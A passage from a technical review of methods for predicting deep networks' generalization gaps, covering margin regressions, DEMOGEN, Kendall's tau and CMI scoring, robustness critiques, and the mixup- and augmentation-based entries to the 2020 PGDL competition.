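| Predictor | Nine-layer networks, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
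| All 20 numbers | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Without dividing by total variation | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Without logarithms | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Best four of the 20 numbers | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Input layer only | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| Output margins scaled by weight norms | 0.70 | not tested | not tested |
| Input margins from the Jacobian | negative | negative | negative |
| Margin loss of Elsayed and colleagues | negative | negative | negative |

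The last three rows are earlier methods. The output margins come from a theoretical bound on the gap by Peter Bartlett and colleagues, which does not apply directly to networks with shortcuts. Jiang and colleagues concede that Bartlett's group wanted a provable upper limit, not a close estimate. The comparison also favours Jiang's method because it uses 20 numbers, while the baselines use four or five. With only its best four numbers, it still beat the bound on the nine-layer networks, but it lost about half its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ResNets.

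The hidden layers matter most for those ResNets. Input margins alone predicted almost nothing, and the best single layer reached only 0.33. Most of the predictive power came from combining layers.

In the fitted formula, larger margins do not always predict smaller gaps. For the nine-layer networks, the coefficient is −1.60 for the median input margin and +2.41 for the upper quartile, so a larger upper quartile raises the predicted gap if the other 19 numbers stay fixed. Individual coefficients are hard to interpret because the 20 numbers are related to one another. The regression is therefore more useful for predicting the gap than for explaining it. *Position* (2025), which argues that many generalization measures are fragile, still says that margin distributions give better predictions than the smallest margin.

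### DEMOGEN and the need for measured gaps

Jiang and colleagues released their networks as a collection called DEMOGEN, short for Deep Model Generalization. Jiang (2019), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Neural Networks*, describes it as 756 trained networks with their training and test performance, so that others can study generalization without training hundreds of networks themselves. It has three groups:

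- 216 nine-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with gaps of 1 to 35 points
- 216 ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-10, with gaps of 6 to 13.5 points
- 324 ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-100, with gaps of 1 to 75 points

Some of the smallest gaps in DEMOGEN came from weight decay so strong that it lowered training accuracy. Unlike PGDL, DEMOGEN does not keep training accuracy nearly equal across networks.

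The method needs a pool of networks whose generalization gaps have already been measured on test data. In the nine-layer group, fitting the regression required about 194 networks, each tested on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. A researcher with only 2,000 labelled flower images, all needed for training, could not fit the regression on them. The method would help only if a formula fitted on other datasets also worked on flowers.

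Later predictors of numerical gaps also need networks whose test performance is known. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) beat the margin predictor on DEMOGEN by testing networks on generated images, but it used a separate pool of classifiers with known test accuracies to convert its measurements into predictions. *Hyper-Representations* (2021) predicts gaps from a network's weights and learns from networks with known gaps.

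### Transfer to other architectures and datasets

As a first check, Jiang and colleagues pooled their groups of networks. On held-out networks, *R*² was 0.88 for one regression covering both architectures on CIFAR-10, 0.95 for one covering ResNets on both datasets, and 0.93 for one covering all 756 networks. The splits were random, so the data used for fitting included networks of every architecture and dataset, and nobody tested the formula on an architecture or dataset absent from those data. Pooling can also raise *R*² by itself if average gaps differ between groups, because a formula can then predict part of the variation just by distinguishing the groups.

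Yak, Gonzalvo and Mazzawi (2019), in *Towards Task and Architecture-Independent Generalization Gap Predictors*, ran a stricter test on much simpler problems. Their networks classified points on a plane as belonging to one of two interleaved spirals. They made 27 versions of this task that differed in the number of loops, the amount of noise and the number of training points (50, 100 or 200), and generated each version five times. With 100 sets of hyperparameters, this gave up to 13,500 small fully connected networks with one to four hidden layers. Because they could generate unlimited data, they measured each network's gap on a million new points.

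They summarized the margins at each layer by five percentiles and tried three kinds of predictor. A linear regression and a small neural network used each percentile summed over the layers, so networks of any depth gave five numbers. A recurrent neural network processed the layers one after another. The table gives *R*² on networks left out of the fitting.

| Predictor | Separate predictor for each dataset | One predictor for all datasets | One predictor, new datasets |
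|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.956 | 0.390 | 0.338 |
| Small neural network | 0.965 | 0.502 | 0.464 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.959 | 0.584 | 0.555 |

Within a dataset, margins worked as well for Yak and colleagues as they had for Jiang and colleagues. The linear regression still scored 0.956 on networks whose exact combination of depth, widths and training settings was absent from the fitting pool, although the individual values, such as one to four hidden layers, did appear in it. This result eases a concern about DEMOGEN, where Jiang and colleagues trained each configuration two or three times, so a network left out of the fitting could have had a near-copy in the pool.

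Most of the drop in accuracy came from fitting one predictor to all 27 versions of the spiral dataset, before any testing on new datasets. This alone lowered the linear regression's score from 0.956 to 0.390. Yak and colleagues explain that tightly coiled spirals tend to give small input margins and loosely coiled ones large margins, so margin size depends on the problem as well as on how well the network generalizes. The best predictor's average error in estimating the gap rose from 2.0 points when each dataset had its own predictor to 5.6 points on new datasets. The new datasets were also spirals, far more similar to those used to fit the predictor than a flower dataset is to CIFAR-10.

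This matters less for ranking networks trained on the same data, because the difficulty of the problem affects all of their margins. The ranking can then be done without the regression, and so without measured gaps. Mouton ranks networks by their average margin, with smaller margins predicting larger gaps. Some PGDL entrants and later researchers also ranked networks by margin, but measured it on perturbed images or allowed only certain kinds of change.

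## How predictors are checked against held-out accuracy (2019–2020)

Researchers who proposed predictors in 2018 and 2019 mostly tested them on networks they had trained themselves, and each group reported its results differently, for example as a scatter plot, a correlation with test loss or *R*². A fair comparison needs one collection of networks and one score. To make one, a researcher trains many networks with different hyperparameters, measures each network's gap on held-out data, computes the predictor from the weights and training data alone, and compares the predictor's values with the measured gaps.

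### Forty measures on ten thousand networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran the first large study of this kind. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of three values for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay, optimizer and dropout (the share of units switched off at random during training). This gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. They repeated the experiment five times and also ran it once on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, for a total of more than 10,000 networks. They computed over 40 generalization measures on each.

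They stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01 and discarded the few that never reached it. This kept any measure from scoring well just by tracking how far each network had been trained, a precaution PGDL also took later. They left out data augmentation for a similar reason. Networks trained on augmented images often could not reach the target loss and also generalized better, so any measure related to training loss could have ranked the networks well just by reflecting whether augmentation was used.

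Sharpness measures, which perturb the weights, did best overall. Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and some ranked the networks in reverse order. The variation in the gradient between small batches of examples at the end of training was surprisingly informative about generalization.

None of the measures listed altered the training images. The closest was the norm of the gradient with respect to the input, which is related to the Jacobian norm. The list also included a margin, but it was a difference in raw scores rather than a distance to the decision boundary.

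### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. For every pair of networks, one checks whether the network with the larger predictor value also has the larger gap:

τ = (pairs ordered correctly − pairs ordered wrongly) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and random guessing gives about 0. If there are no ties and *p* is the share of pairs ordered correctly, τ = 2*p* − 1, so a τ of 0.5 means the predictor ordered 75% of the pairs correctly.

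The weakness of τ is that a predictor can score fairly well by tracking one influential hyperparameter. In the 2019 study, deeper networks had smaller gaps. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a predictor that captured depth perfectly and guessed between networks of equal depth would reach a τ of 0.362 on their networks. That is about as high as the best weight-size measures scored, although it uses no information about the trained weights.

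In an example with four invented networks, the predictor is correctly larger for the shallow networks but incorrectly larger for those trained with small batches.

| Network | Depth | Batch size | Gap (points) | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 32 | 24 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 128 | 28 | 9 |
| C | 8 | 32 | 14 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 128 | 18 | 3 |

The predictor orders four of the six pairs correctly (A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D) and two wrongly (A–B and C–D). So τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33, even though the predictor is wrong about batch size every time.

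Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differ in a single hyperparameter. They averaged these values for each hyperparameter to get ψ, and then averaged the seven ψ values to get a summary called Ψ. In the example:

- only depth differs in A–C and B–D, both correct, so ψ for depth is 1
- only batch size differs in A–B and C–D, both wrong, so ψ for batch size is −1
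- Ψ = (1 − 1)/2 = 0

The predictor that captures only depth has a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of 0.11. The table gives both statistics for some of the measures on the CIFAR-10 networks. Jiang and colleagues also included an "oracle", the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points, to show how a very good predictor would score.

| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
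| Path norm (squared weights multiplied along each path through the network) | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Gradient variation at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Inverse of the score margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Bound based on the spectral norms of the layers | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| True gap plus noise | 0.714 | 0.487 |

Sharpness beat the noisy oracle on Ψ but was far behind it on τ. Changing a single hyperparameter often changes the gap only slightly, so two points of noise can easily reverse the order within the small groups used to compute Ψ. Gaps differ more across the whole collection, which τ ranks, so the same noise affects τ less.

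The input gradient norm, the measure most closely related to perturbing the data, had a τ of 0.64 on the SVHN networks but a Ψ of only 0.22. It ordered networks of different depths almost perfectly (ψ = 0.996) but tended to order networks trained with different learning rates in reverse (ψ = −0.23). A high τ on a collection with varied depths is therefore weak evidence for a sensitivity measure.

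### Deriving the CMI score

Ψ still measures correlation, and a hyperparameter can change both the predictor and the gap without the two having anything else to do with each other. Jiang and colleagues proposed a second statistic, based on conditional mutual information (CMI), to measure how much the predictor says about the gap once some hyperparameters are known. PGDL later adopted it as the only basis for its ranking. The calculation has five steps:

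1. For every pair of networks, record two signs. Let *u* be +1 if the first network has the larger predictor value and −1 otherwise, and let *v* be the same for the gap.
2. Choose a set of hyperparameters to treat as known, and group the networks that share their values. With two learning rates and two depths, there are four groups. Compare networks only within a group.
3. In each group, count how often each of the four combinations of *u* and *v* occurs, and compute the mutual information, the sum over the combinations of *P*(*u*, *v*) × log₂[*P*(*u*, *v*) / (*P*(*u*) × *P*(*v*))]. It is zero if *u* says nothing about *v*.
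4. Average the information over the groups and divide by the average entropy of *v*, which is the uncertainty about the order of the gaps before one looks at the predictor. The result lies between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat for other sets of known hyperparameters and keep the smallest result. Jiang and colleagues used sets of up to two hyperparameters. Multiplying by 100 gives the CMI score.

With one group and no ties, this reduces to a short formula. Count each pair in both orders, so that *u* and *v* are each +1 half the time. If the predictor orders a share *p* of pairs correctly, the two combinations where the signs agree each have probability *p*/2, and the two where they disagree each have probability (1 − *p*)/2. The product *P*(*u*) × *P*(*v*) is always 1/4, so

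information = *p* log₂(2*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(2(1 − *p*)) = 1 − *H*(*p*)

where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the binary entropy in bits. The entropy of *v* is exactly one bit, so dividing by it changes nothing. For *p* = 0.75, *H* is 0.811 and the score is 18.9.

| Pairs ordered correctly | Kendall's τ | CMI score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.50 | 18.9 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.0 |
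| 60% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 18.9 |
| 78% | 0.56 | 24.0 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 53.1 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 100.0 |

The score is far from linear in the percentage of pairs ordered correctly. Going from 50% to 60% adds three points, while going from 90% to 100% adds 47. A score as low as 20 corresponds to about three correct pairs out of four, at least in the set of groups that gave the minimum.

The first row shows that the score doesn't depend on direction. A predictor that gets 75% of pairs wrong scores as well as one that gets 75% right, because anyone who knew it was backwards could reverse it. In the extreme case of the four networks above, the predictor orders two thirds of the pairs correctly and scores 8.2 when nothing is known about the networks. Once depth is known, A–B and C–D are the only pairs left to compare, and the predictor scores 100 because it gets both wrong. The minimum score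 is 8.2.

In the 2019 results, with no hyperparameters known, the spectral bound scored higher than the best sharpness measure (21.9 versus 17.4), even though it ranked the networks backwards. Much of the bound's information came from depth, and its score fell to 8.1 once depth was known. When the score was the minimum over pairs of known hyperparameters, the spectral bound scored 3.6 and sharpness scored 5.4. The parameter count scored 0 because depth and width together determine it.

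Ignoring direction when scoring predictors matters most to someone with a new dataset and no measured generalization gaps. A predictor can score well on two datasets even if it ranks networks correctly on one and backwards on the other, so the user would not know whether to reverse its ranking on a third.

### The PGDL competition

Most researchers cannot train thousands of networks to test one idea, so in 2020 Jiang and colleagues organised the PGDL competition, in which entrants wrote only the code for a predictor. According to CodaLab's *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020), the development phase opened on 14 July, the final phase began on 22 October, and the competition closed on 1 November.

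The collection has 550 networks in eight tasks, each with its own dataset, architecture and set of hyperparameters. There is no Task 3. Mouton lists the composition:

| Task | Networks | Architecture | Dataset | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | VGG-like | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 66.8–86.3% |
| 2 | 54 | Network in Network | SVHN | 73,257 | 70.3–95.1% |
| 4 | 96 | Fully convolutional | CINIC-10 | 36,000 | 53.9–67.9% |
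| 5 | 64 | Fully convolutional | CINIC-10 | 36,000 | 25.3–66.7% |
| 6 | 96 | Network in Network | Oxford Flowers | 2,040 | 58.4–73.9% |
| 7 | 48 | Network in Network | Oxford Pets | 3,680 | 44.8–51.8% |
| 8 | 64 | VGG-like | Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 | 90.4–93.6% |
| 9 | 32 | Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 84.4–93.1% |

VGG-like networks end in fully connected layers. Network in Network models instead average each filter's output over the image, which takes fewer parameters. CINIC-10 has ten classes, Oxford Pets has 37, and Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing. Tasks 4 and 5 differ only in batch normalization, a rescaling step between layers, which Task 5 omits. None of the networks has shortcut connections like those in DEMOGEN's ResNets.

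Entrants could download Tasks 1 and 2. The organisers kept Tasks 4 and 5 on their server, where they ran submitted code and posted the scores, accepting up to five submissions a day. Tasks 6 to 9 stayed hidden until the final phase and alone decided the ranking. Hiding these tasks protects against predictors tuned to particular networks, much as a test set protects against overfitting. The written rules allowed one final submission, but Mouton reports that entrants had three attempts, which weakens the protection slightly.

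A submission could not connect to the internet or contain a copy of a dataset. On the development tasks, the target was about five minutes per network. Code that finished those tasks in time then ran on the final tasks with no time limit.

The development and final tasks differ in whether networks trained on altered images, which matters for predictors that use such images. According to the organisers' description, no networks in the development tasks (1, 2, 4 and 5) trained with augmentation. Among the final tasks, Task 9 used random flips and crops, and Tasks 6 and 7 applied automatically chosen image changes to half of the examples. An entrant who tested networks on cropped images therefore developed the method on networks that had never trained on crops, and the organisers graded it partly on networks that had.

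The organisers trained every network to nearly 100% training accuracy, or to a fixed loss, but small differences remained. In the competition forum post *explain the baseline behavior*, charlesmartin14 (2020) reported that training accuracy had an average score of 7.6 on the two public tasks, compared with 5.5 for the organisers' sharpness baseline. An organiser replied that the accuracies should all be above 99%, and that getting hundreds of networks to exactly 100% was very hard. Scores of a few points on these tasks may therefore reflect little more than how completely each network was trained.

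The same thread shows that the statistics can give very different results. The sharpness baseline scored only 0.5 on Task 1, but when charlesmartin14 split the networks into six subsets by identification number, τ within the subsets ranged from 0.49 to 0.82. This may be because sharpness ranks similar networks well but shifts between architectures for reasons unrelated to the generalization gap. The organiser added that sharpness had worked in the 2019 study because those networks resembled the ones in Task 2, where the baseline scored 10.4.

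An organiser answered a question from zhanyu (2020), in *About the weak and strong baselines*, by reporting that an oracle given the true gap to within one percentage point scored about 60 on the public tasks. By the one-group formula, this corresponds to ordering about 92% of pairs correctly. Even this oracle falls well short of 100 because many networks have almost equal gaps.

### What the causal reading of CMI assumes

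The organisers described the score as a test of whether a predictor is causally informative about generalization. The idea comes from the Inductive Causation algorithm, which builds a causal graph from observed data. The algorithm starts with a link between every two quantities and removes a link if the two become independent once some set of other quantities is known. The score takes a minimum because a single set of known hyperparameters that reduces the information to zero is enough to remove the link between predictor and gap.

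This reading depends on the graph that Jiang and colleagues assumed in 2019, in which hyperparameters affect the gap only through some property of the trained network that a measure could capture. If that assumption holds, a predictor that still carries information about the gap once the hyperparameters are known may be that property or be related to it.

Conditioning on at most two hyperparameters also can't rule out a common cause. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, point out that if three or more hyperparameters influence both the predictor and the gap, fixing two of them leaves the others free to create an association. Conditioning on all of them doesn't help, because each group would then contain a single configuration, and both the information and the entropy would fall to zero. The score therefore can't establish a causal link,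 though a score of zero is good evidence that there is no useful causal link.

A stronger test would change the measured property directly and check whether the generalization gap also changes. Dziugaite and colleagues give a simple case where it would not. A linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of its weight vector, so doubling every weight doubles the norm but leaves the error unchanged. A bound based on the norm can still track the error of classifiers trained in the standard way, because the training rule makes the norm depend on the data. Such a predictor is useful for choosing between networks trained that way, but it would fail if someone rescaled the weights afterwards.

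### Average scores and worst cases

Dziugaite and colleagues agreed with comparing predictors on thousands of networks but objected to averaging the results across settings. They argued that a theory of generalization should hold in every setting it claims to cover, and that an average can hide a setting where the theory always fails. For example, a measure that is right in 95% of settings and wrong every time in the other 5% has an average error of only 5%.

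"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" (2020) evaluates measures on Network in Network models trained with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN) and training-set size (6,250 to 50,000 images), using ten random seeds for each. An environment is a pair of configurations that differ in one hyperparameter, such as depth 2 and depth 3. Ten seeds for each configuration give 100 pairs of networks. The sign-error is the share of these pairs whose generalization gaps a measure puts in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs whose gaps differ clearly. The robust sign-error is the highest sign-error in any environment.

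Their method also removes pairs of networks that the test set can't separate. If two measured gaps differ by 2ε, and each comes from *m* test images, a standard inequality guarantees that their order is right with probability at least (1 − 2e^(−2*m*ε²))². They discarded pairs where this bound was below 0.5. With 10,000 test images, the cutoff is ε = 0.98 points, so they dropped any pair whose gaps differed by less than about two points. Of 4,000 environments that varied the width, only 328 had enough pairs left, because width made little difference to the gap in these networks.

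PGDL's score has no such filter. All 64 networks in Task 8 lie within 3.2 points of one another, so such a filter would probably remove many pairs there. Part of a predictor's score on the task therefore depends on differences that the test set measures poorly.

Dziugaite and colleagues evaluated 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs. For every measure, there was at least one environment in which it ordered all the pairs wrongly. The details are more encouraging in places:

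- Most measures predicted the effect of a larger training set, but some based on weight norms grew with more data when the network was shallow and narrow, so they wrongly predicted a larger gap.
- Depth defeated most measures in most environments. The exceptions were a few sharpness measures, whose failures came almost entirely from CIFAR-10. On SVHN alone, the path norm was right in every depth environment.
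- No measure was reliable for width, even in the environments that survived the filter.

The maximum over so many environments is arguably a very severe standard, since a single odd combination of settings decides it. Dziugaite and colleagues also reported the 90th percentile, which was close to zero for many measures on SVHN. When they grouped environments more broadly, for example by combining all comparisons between depth 2 and depth 3, the worst error of some sharpness and path measures fell well below 1. The maximum is most useful for finding where a measure fails, but for someone choosing between networks, how often it fails on networks like theirs matters more.

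The two studies also disagree about predictors' average scores. Jiang and colleagues found several measures that predicted the effect of depth on CIFAR-10 well, while Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than chance. The studies used networks with different ranges of depth and width, and most of the 2019 networks used dropout while the later ones did not. A predictor's average score therefore depends partly on which networks are trained. Neither study tested predictors that alter the training images, so the failures they found don't directly apply to those methods.

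PGDL's final ranking used the mean score over the four final tasks, so an entry could win despite a score near zero on one of them. An organiser wrote on the forum that they had considered using the minimum over tasks but decided it might be too harsh for a competition.

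## Mixed and augmented training images in the 2020 competition

The top three entries in the PGDL competition all used altered training images. The winners averaged pairs of images with the same label, the runners-up flipped, cropped and recoloured images, and the third-placed team blended random pairs. The organisers ranked the 24 entries by their mean CMI score (from 0 to 100) on the four final tasks. The winners scored 22.92, and the next two teams scored about 10 each. Some of these teams' predictors had scored three or four times as high on the development tasks.

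### The winning predictor

Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, multiplied two numbers. One is the network's error on blended training images, which they call label-wise mixup and which is a form of within-class mixup:

1. Take two training images, *x*₁ and *x*₂, with the same label.
2. Blend them pixel by pixel into λ*x*₁ + (1 − λ)*x*₂, with λ fixed at 0.5, so that each pixel is the average of the two originals.
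3. Run the trained network on the blend, and count a mistake if any other class scores at least as high as the shared label.
4. Compute the share of mistakes for each class, and add up the shares.

Adding the shares instead of averaging them doesn't affect the ranking, since all networks in a task have the same classes. The PGDL networks classify nearly all their original training images correctly, so the sum is close to the number of classes times the difference between the vicinal risk on blends and the training error.

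The other number is the Davies-Bouldin index, a standard measure of how well data fall into separate clusters. Natekar and Sharma computed it on ordinary training images, so only half of the winning predictor involves a perturbation. They took the images' representations at one layer and treated each class as a cluster. Let *S*ᵢ be the scatter of class *i*, the typical distance of its representations from their average, and let *M*ᵢⱼ be the distance between the averages of classes *i* and *j*. With *K* classes,

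index = (1/*K*) × Σᵢ maxⱼ (*S*ᵢ + *S*ⱼ) / *M*ᵢⱼ, where *j* runs over the classes other than *i*

Suppose a network sorts images into cats, dogs and trucks, with scatters of 2, 3 and 1. The cat and dog averages are 5 apart, the cat and truck averages are 10 apart, and the dog and truck averages are 8 apart.

- The ratios are (2 + 3)/5 = 1.0 for cats and dogs, (2 + 1)/10 = 0.3 for cats and trucks, and (3 + 1)/8 = 0.5 for dogs and trucks.
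- The largest ratio is 1.0 for cats, 1.0 for dogs and 0.5 for trucks, so the index is 2.5/3 = 0.83.
- If the network misclassifies 10% of cat blends, 12% of dog blends and 2% of truck blends, the mixup error is 0.24.
- The predictor is 0.83 × 0.24 = 0.20.

A second network with the same mixup error but twice the distance between classes would score 0.10, so the predictor would rank its gap as smaller.

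Natekar and Sharma preferred a ratio because networks of different shapes have representations on different scales, and the scale cancels out in a ratio. An error rate also has no scale, so they could multiply it by the ratio. They also found that averaging the ratios over all rival classes worked better on most tasks than taking the largest. In the example, averaging would lower the index from 0.83 to 0.60.

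The second factor in Natekar and Sharma's formula is the error rate on the blends, although Mouton describes it as the accuracy. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (Schiff, Quanz and colleagues, 2021) also gives the winning measure as the index times one minus the accuracy. Multiplying by accuracy would make little sense, because a poorly generalizing network should have a high index but a low accuracy on blends, and the two would partly cancel.

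The calculation takes little compute. Natekar and Sharma report that 1% of the training images, or 500 images for CIFAR-10, gives reasonable estimates. For Oxford Flowers, 1% would be 20 images from 102 classes, too few to find many pairs with the same label. Someone with a dataset that small would need all of it, but its 20 images per class would give 190 pairs per class, or 19,380 blends in total.

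### Reasons for blending within a class

Natekar and Sharma saw several problems with ordinary augmentations. Choosing them requires knowing which changes preserve the label. Mirroring preserves the label of a cat image but not of an image of the digit 2, and for less familiar kinds of data the right changes may be hard to guess. A change can also move an image into a region unlike anything in the training set, where every network's predictions are more or less random and good networks look no better than bad ones.

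Blending needs no knowledge of the images, and it moves each example towards another one that the network has seen. It also works on hidden-layer representations, a variant called manifold mixup. But a blended image isn't necessarily realistic. The average of two cat photographs looks like a double exposure, which few test images resemble.

They mixed only images from the same class because an even blend of a cat and a dog has no correct label. Training with mixup teaches a network to give in-between answers for such images, but a network trained without it will probably do badly on them however well it generalizes. They expected the network to behave more smoothly within a class.

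Blending could also expose memorized wrong labels. If someone labelled a dog as a cat and the network memorized the mistake, a blend of that dog with a real cat will probably not be classified as a cat. One wrong label affects every pair that includes that image, so if 10% of the labels are wrong, 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the pairs contain at least one wrongly labelled image.

Natekar and Sharma illustrate this argument with a diagram but report no experiment on it. The property would be useful because margins can fail to show that a network has memorized its labels. *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (2021) compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with true labels and a generalization gap of 12.9 points, the other with random labels and a gap of 89.7 points. Their margins at a hidden layer hardly differed until the researchers rescaled them by a measure that accounts for how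 the classes cluster.

Using only λ = 0.5 is a simplification. Schiff and colleagues object that two networks can have the same accuracy there even if their accuracy fell at different rates as λ approached 0.5.

### Margins on blended and augmented images

Natekar and Sharma used their other two attempts at the final tasks to test margins on altered images. They calculated normalized margins at hidden layers, as Jiang and colleagues had in 2018. They then averaged the summary statistics of the margin distribution and negated the result instead of fitting a regression, which would have required networks with known generalization gaps.

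They altered the images because margins on the training images can fail to distinguish two networks. Suppose both networks classify every training image and every blend correctly, and the training images are equally far from the boundary in both. Both networks then have zero mixup error and equal ordinary margins. If the blends are 0.5 from the boundary in one network and only 0.1 in the other, the margins on the blends still distinguish the networks.

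One entry measured the margins on blends. The other measured them on images with changed contrast, left-right flips or a zoom of 1 to 15%, with the same random choices for every network. Natekar and Sharma scored these and many other predictors on the two public tasks:

| Predictor | Task 1 (CIFAR-10) | Task 2 (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|
| Margins on original images | 1.87 | 39.95 |
| Margins on augmented images | 5.73 | 44.60 |
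| Margins on blended images | 1.11 | 47.33 |
| Loss on augmented images | 1.54 | 6.61 |
| Within-class mixup error | 0.00 | 22.75 |
| The same, blending at the first convolutional layer | 2.24 | 12.11 |
| Davies-Bouldin index | 1.76 | 7.98 |
| Index × mixup error (winner) | 0.00 | 32.05 |
| Sharpness | 1.77 | 15.85 |

On Task 2, margins on the original images already provided most of the predictive power, and altering the images added only five to seven points. This modestly supports Natekar and Sharma's claim that perturbed margins are more informative than ordinary ones. Margins also predicted generalization better than performance on augmented images, which scored 6.61. The product of the index and the mixup error scored higher on Task 2 than either one alone.

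No predictor in the table works on Task 1. The winning one scored 0.00, which means it gave no information about the order of the generalization gaps for at least one set of known hyperparameters.

Natekar and Sharma raised the Task 1 score of augmented margins from 5.73 to 15.66 by adding changes in hue, saturation and brightness. They raised the score of the Davies-Bouldin index from 1.76 to 25.22 by computing it at the third-from-last layer instead of the first. They present these as sensible choices for someone who knows the data and the architectures. But they needed scores to learn that the third-from-last layer works best, and scores require measured generalization gaps. For the competition they used the first layer, because it was the easiest to compare across architectures.

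Later papers report the winner's scores inconsistently. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* lists 25.22 and 22.19 as the winning predictor's scores on Tasks 1 and 2, but Natekar and Sharma report those numbers for the adjusted index alone. *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* lists the winner's Task 2 score as 42.31, but the team's own report lists 32.05.

### The runner-up's penalties

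Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021), in *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*, started from the idea that a network that generalizes well should not change its answer when an image changes without losing its key features. Their predictor is a running total of penalties:

1. Run the network on a training image and record the predicted class and its probability.
2. Augment the image and run the network again.
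3. If the predicted class is the same, add the difference between its two probabilities.
4. If the predicted class has changed, add a fixed penalty that depends on the augmentation.
5. Repeat for every augmentation and every image in a subset of the training data.

A larger total predicts a larger generalization gap. The table gives the fixed penalties in their three final submissions. The Sobel filter reduces an image to its edges, random erasing blanks out a patch, and the virtual adversarial perturbation is a small local change inspired by sharpness measures.

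| Augmentation | First version | Second version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip and saturation together | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| Left-right flip | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sobel filter | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Central crop, resized | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Random erasing | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Saturation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Virtual adversarial perturbation | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score before the final phase** | 33.67 | 40.9 | 41.8 |
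| **Final score** | 9.16 | 9.25 | 10.6 |

For example, a network might correctly classify a cat picture with probability 0.98. After a flip, it predicts "cat" with probability 0.93, which adds 0.05 to the total. It predicts "dog" after a flip with added saturation, which adds 12, and after the Sobel filter, which adds 3. The total is 15.05, nearly all of it from the two changed predictions, so the predictor is close to a weighted count of changed predictions. If every augmentation changed the prediction, the best version of the predictor would add 27 points for that image, 18 of them from the two augmentations that include a flip.

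Aithal and colleagues explain the penalties in terms of shape and texture. Convolutional networks rely heavily on texture, so an augmentation that leaves texture alone, such as a flip, should be easy, and a network that fails on it should be penalized heavily. An augmentation that removes texture, such as the Sobel filter, is hard, so a mistake on it is penalized less.

The penalties only partly follow this rule. Cropping and resizing mostly preserves texture, but in the best version its penalty for a changed answer is 2, against 3 for the Sobel filter. The first version had these two penalties the other way round, as the rule suggests, and scored lower before the final phase, although other penalties also changed. Aithal and colleagues say they set the values empirically. From the first version to the best, the score before the final phase rose by 8.1 points but the final score by only 1.4,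 so most of the improvement did not carry over to new tasks.

### Blended images in a graph, and noise inside the network

*Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs* (Lassance, Béthune and colleagues, 2020) describes the third-place entry, which had a final score of 9.99. The method connects each image in a batch of about 500 to the image with the most similar representation at the network's second-to-last layer, then counts the connections between different classes. More such connections predicted a larger generalization gap.

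They used blended images because a badly overfitted network may separate its own training images perfectly. The best of their earlier versions, which used the original images, averaged 32.6 on Tasks 1 and 2 but 0.37 on Tasks 4 and 5, so results on a few tasks can be misleading. After they added blended images and simplified the measure, the averages were 11.22 on Tasks 1 and 2 and 13.04 on Tasks 4 and 5.

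The final tasks included datasets with many more classes, and Lassance and colleagues had to cut the number of graphs from 80 to one to be sure the code would finish. This lowered their average on Tasks 1 and 2 from 11.22 to 6.26, so the final score probably understates what the method can do.

Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks*, came fifth without altering the images at all. They added random noise to a layer's output, scaled to the size of that output, and measured how much the next layer changed before its activation function:

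β = (1/ν) × ‖change in the next layer‖² / ‖next layer‖²

Here ν is the squared length of the noise divided by the squared length of the layer's output. If β is 1, the relative noise is the same before and after the layer, and if β is 0.2, the layer has reduced it to a fifth. They averaged the logarithm of β over all layers and images, and a larger average predicted a larger gap.

The method scored 6.51 on the final tasks but only 0.10 on Task 1 and 5.23 on Task 2. Averaging β without the logarithm gave 21.17 on Task 2 but 0.20 on Task 4. Morwani and colleagues concluded that different tasks seem to need different measures. Vashisht (2020), in *Final leaderboard does not pick my best submission out of the 3*, asked the organisers why the leaderboard listed a lower-scoring submission, and an organiser replied that the official results used the 6.51 score. The ranking therefore used each team's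 best final score, although teams could not have known beforehand which submission would score best.

### Scores on each task

The table below combines scores from the teams' own reports with the runner-up's scores from *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, which omits Tasks 6 and 7. The third-placed team's scores on Tasks 4 and 5 come from the version with more graphs.

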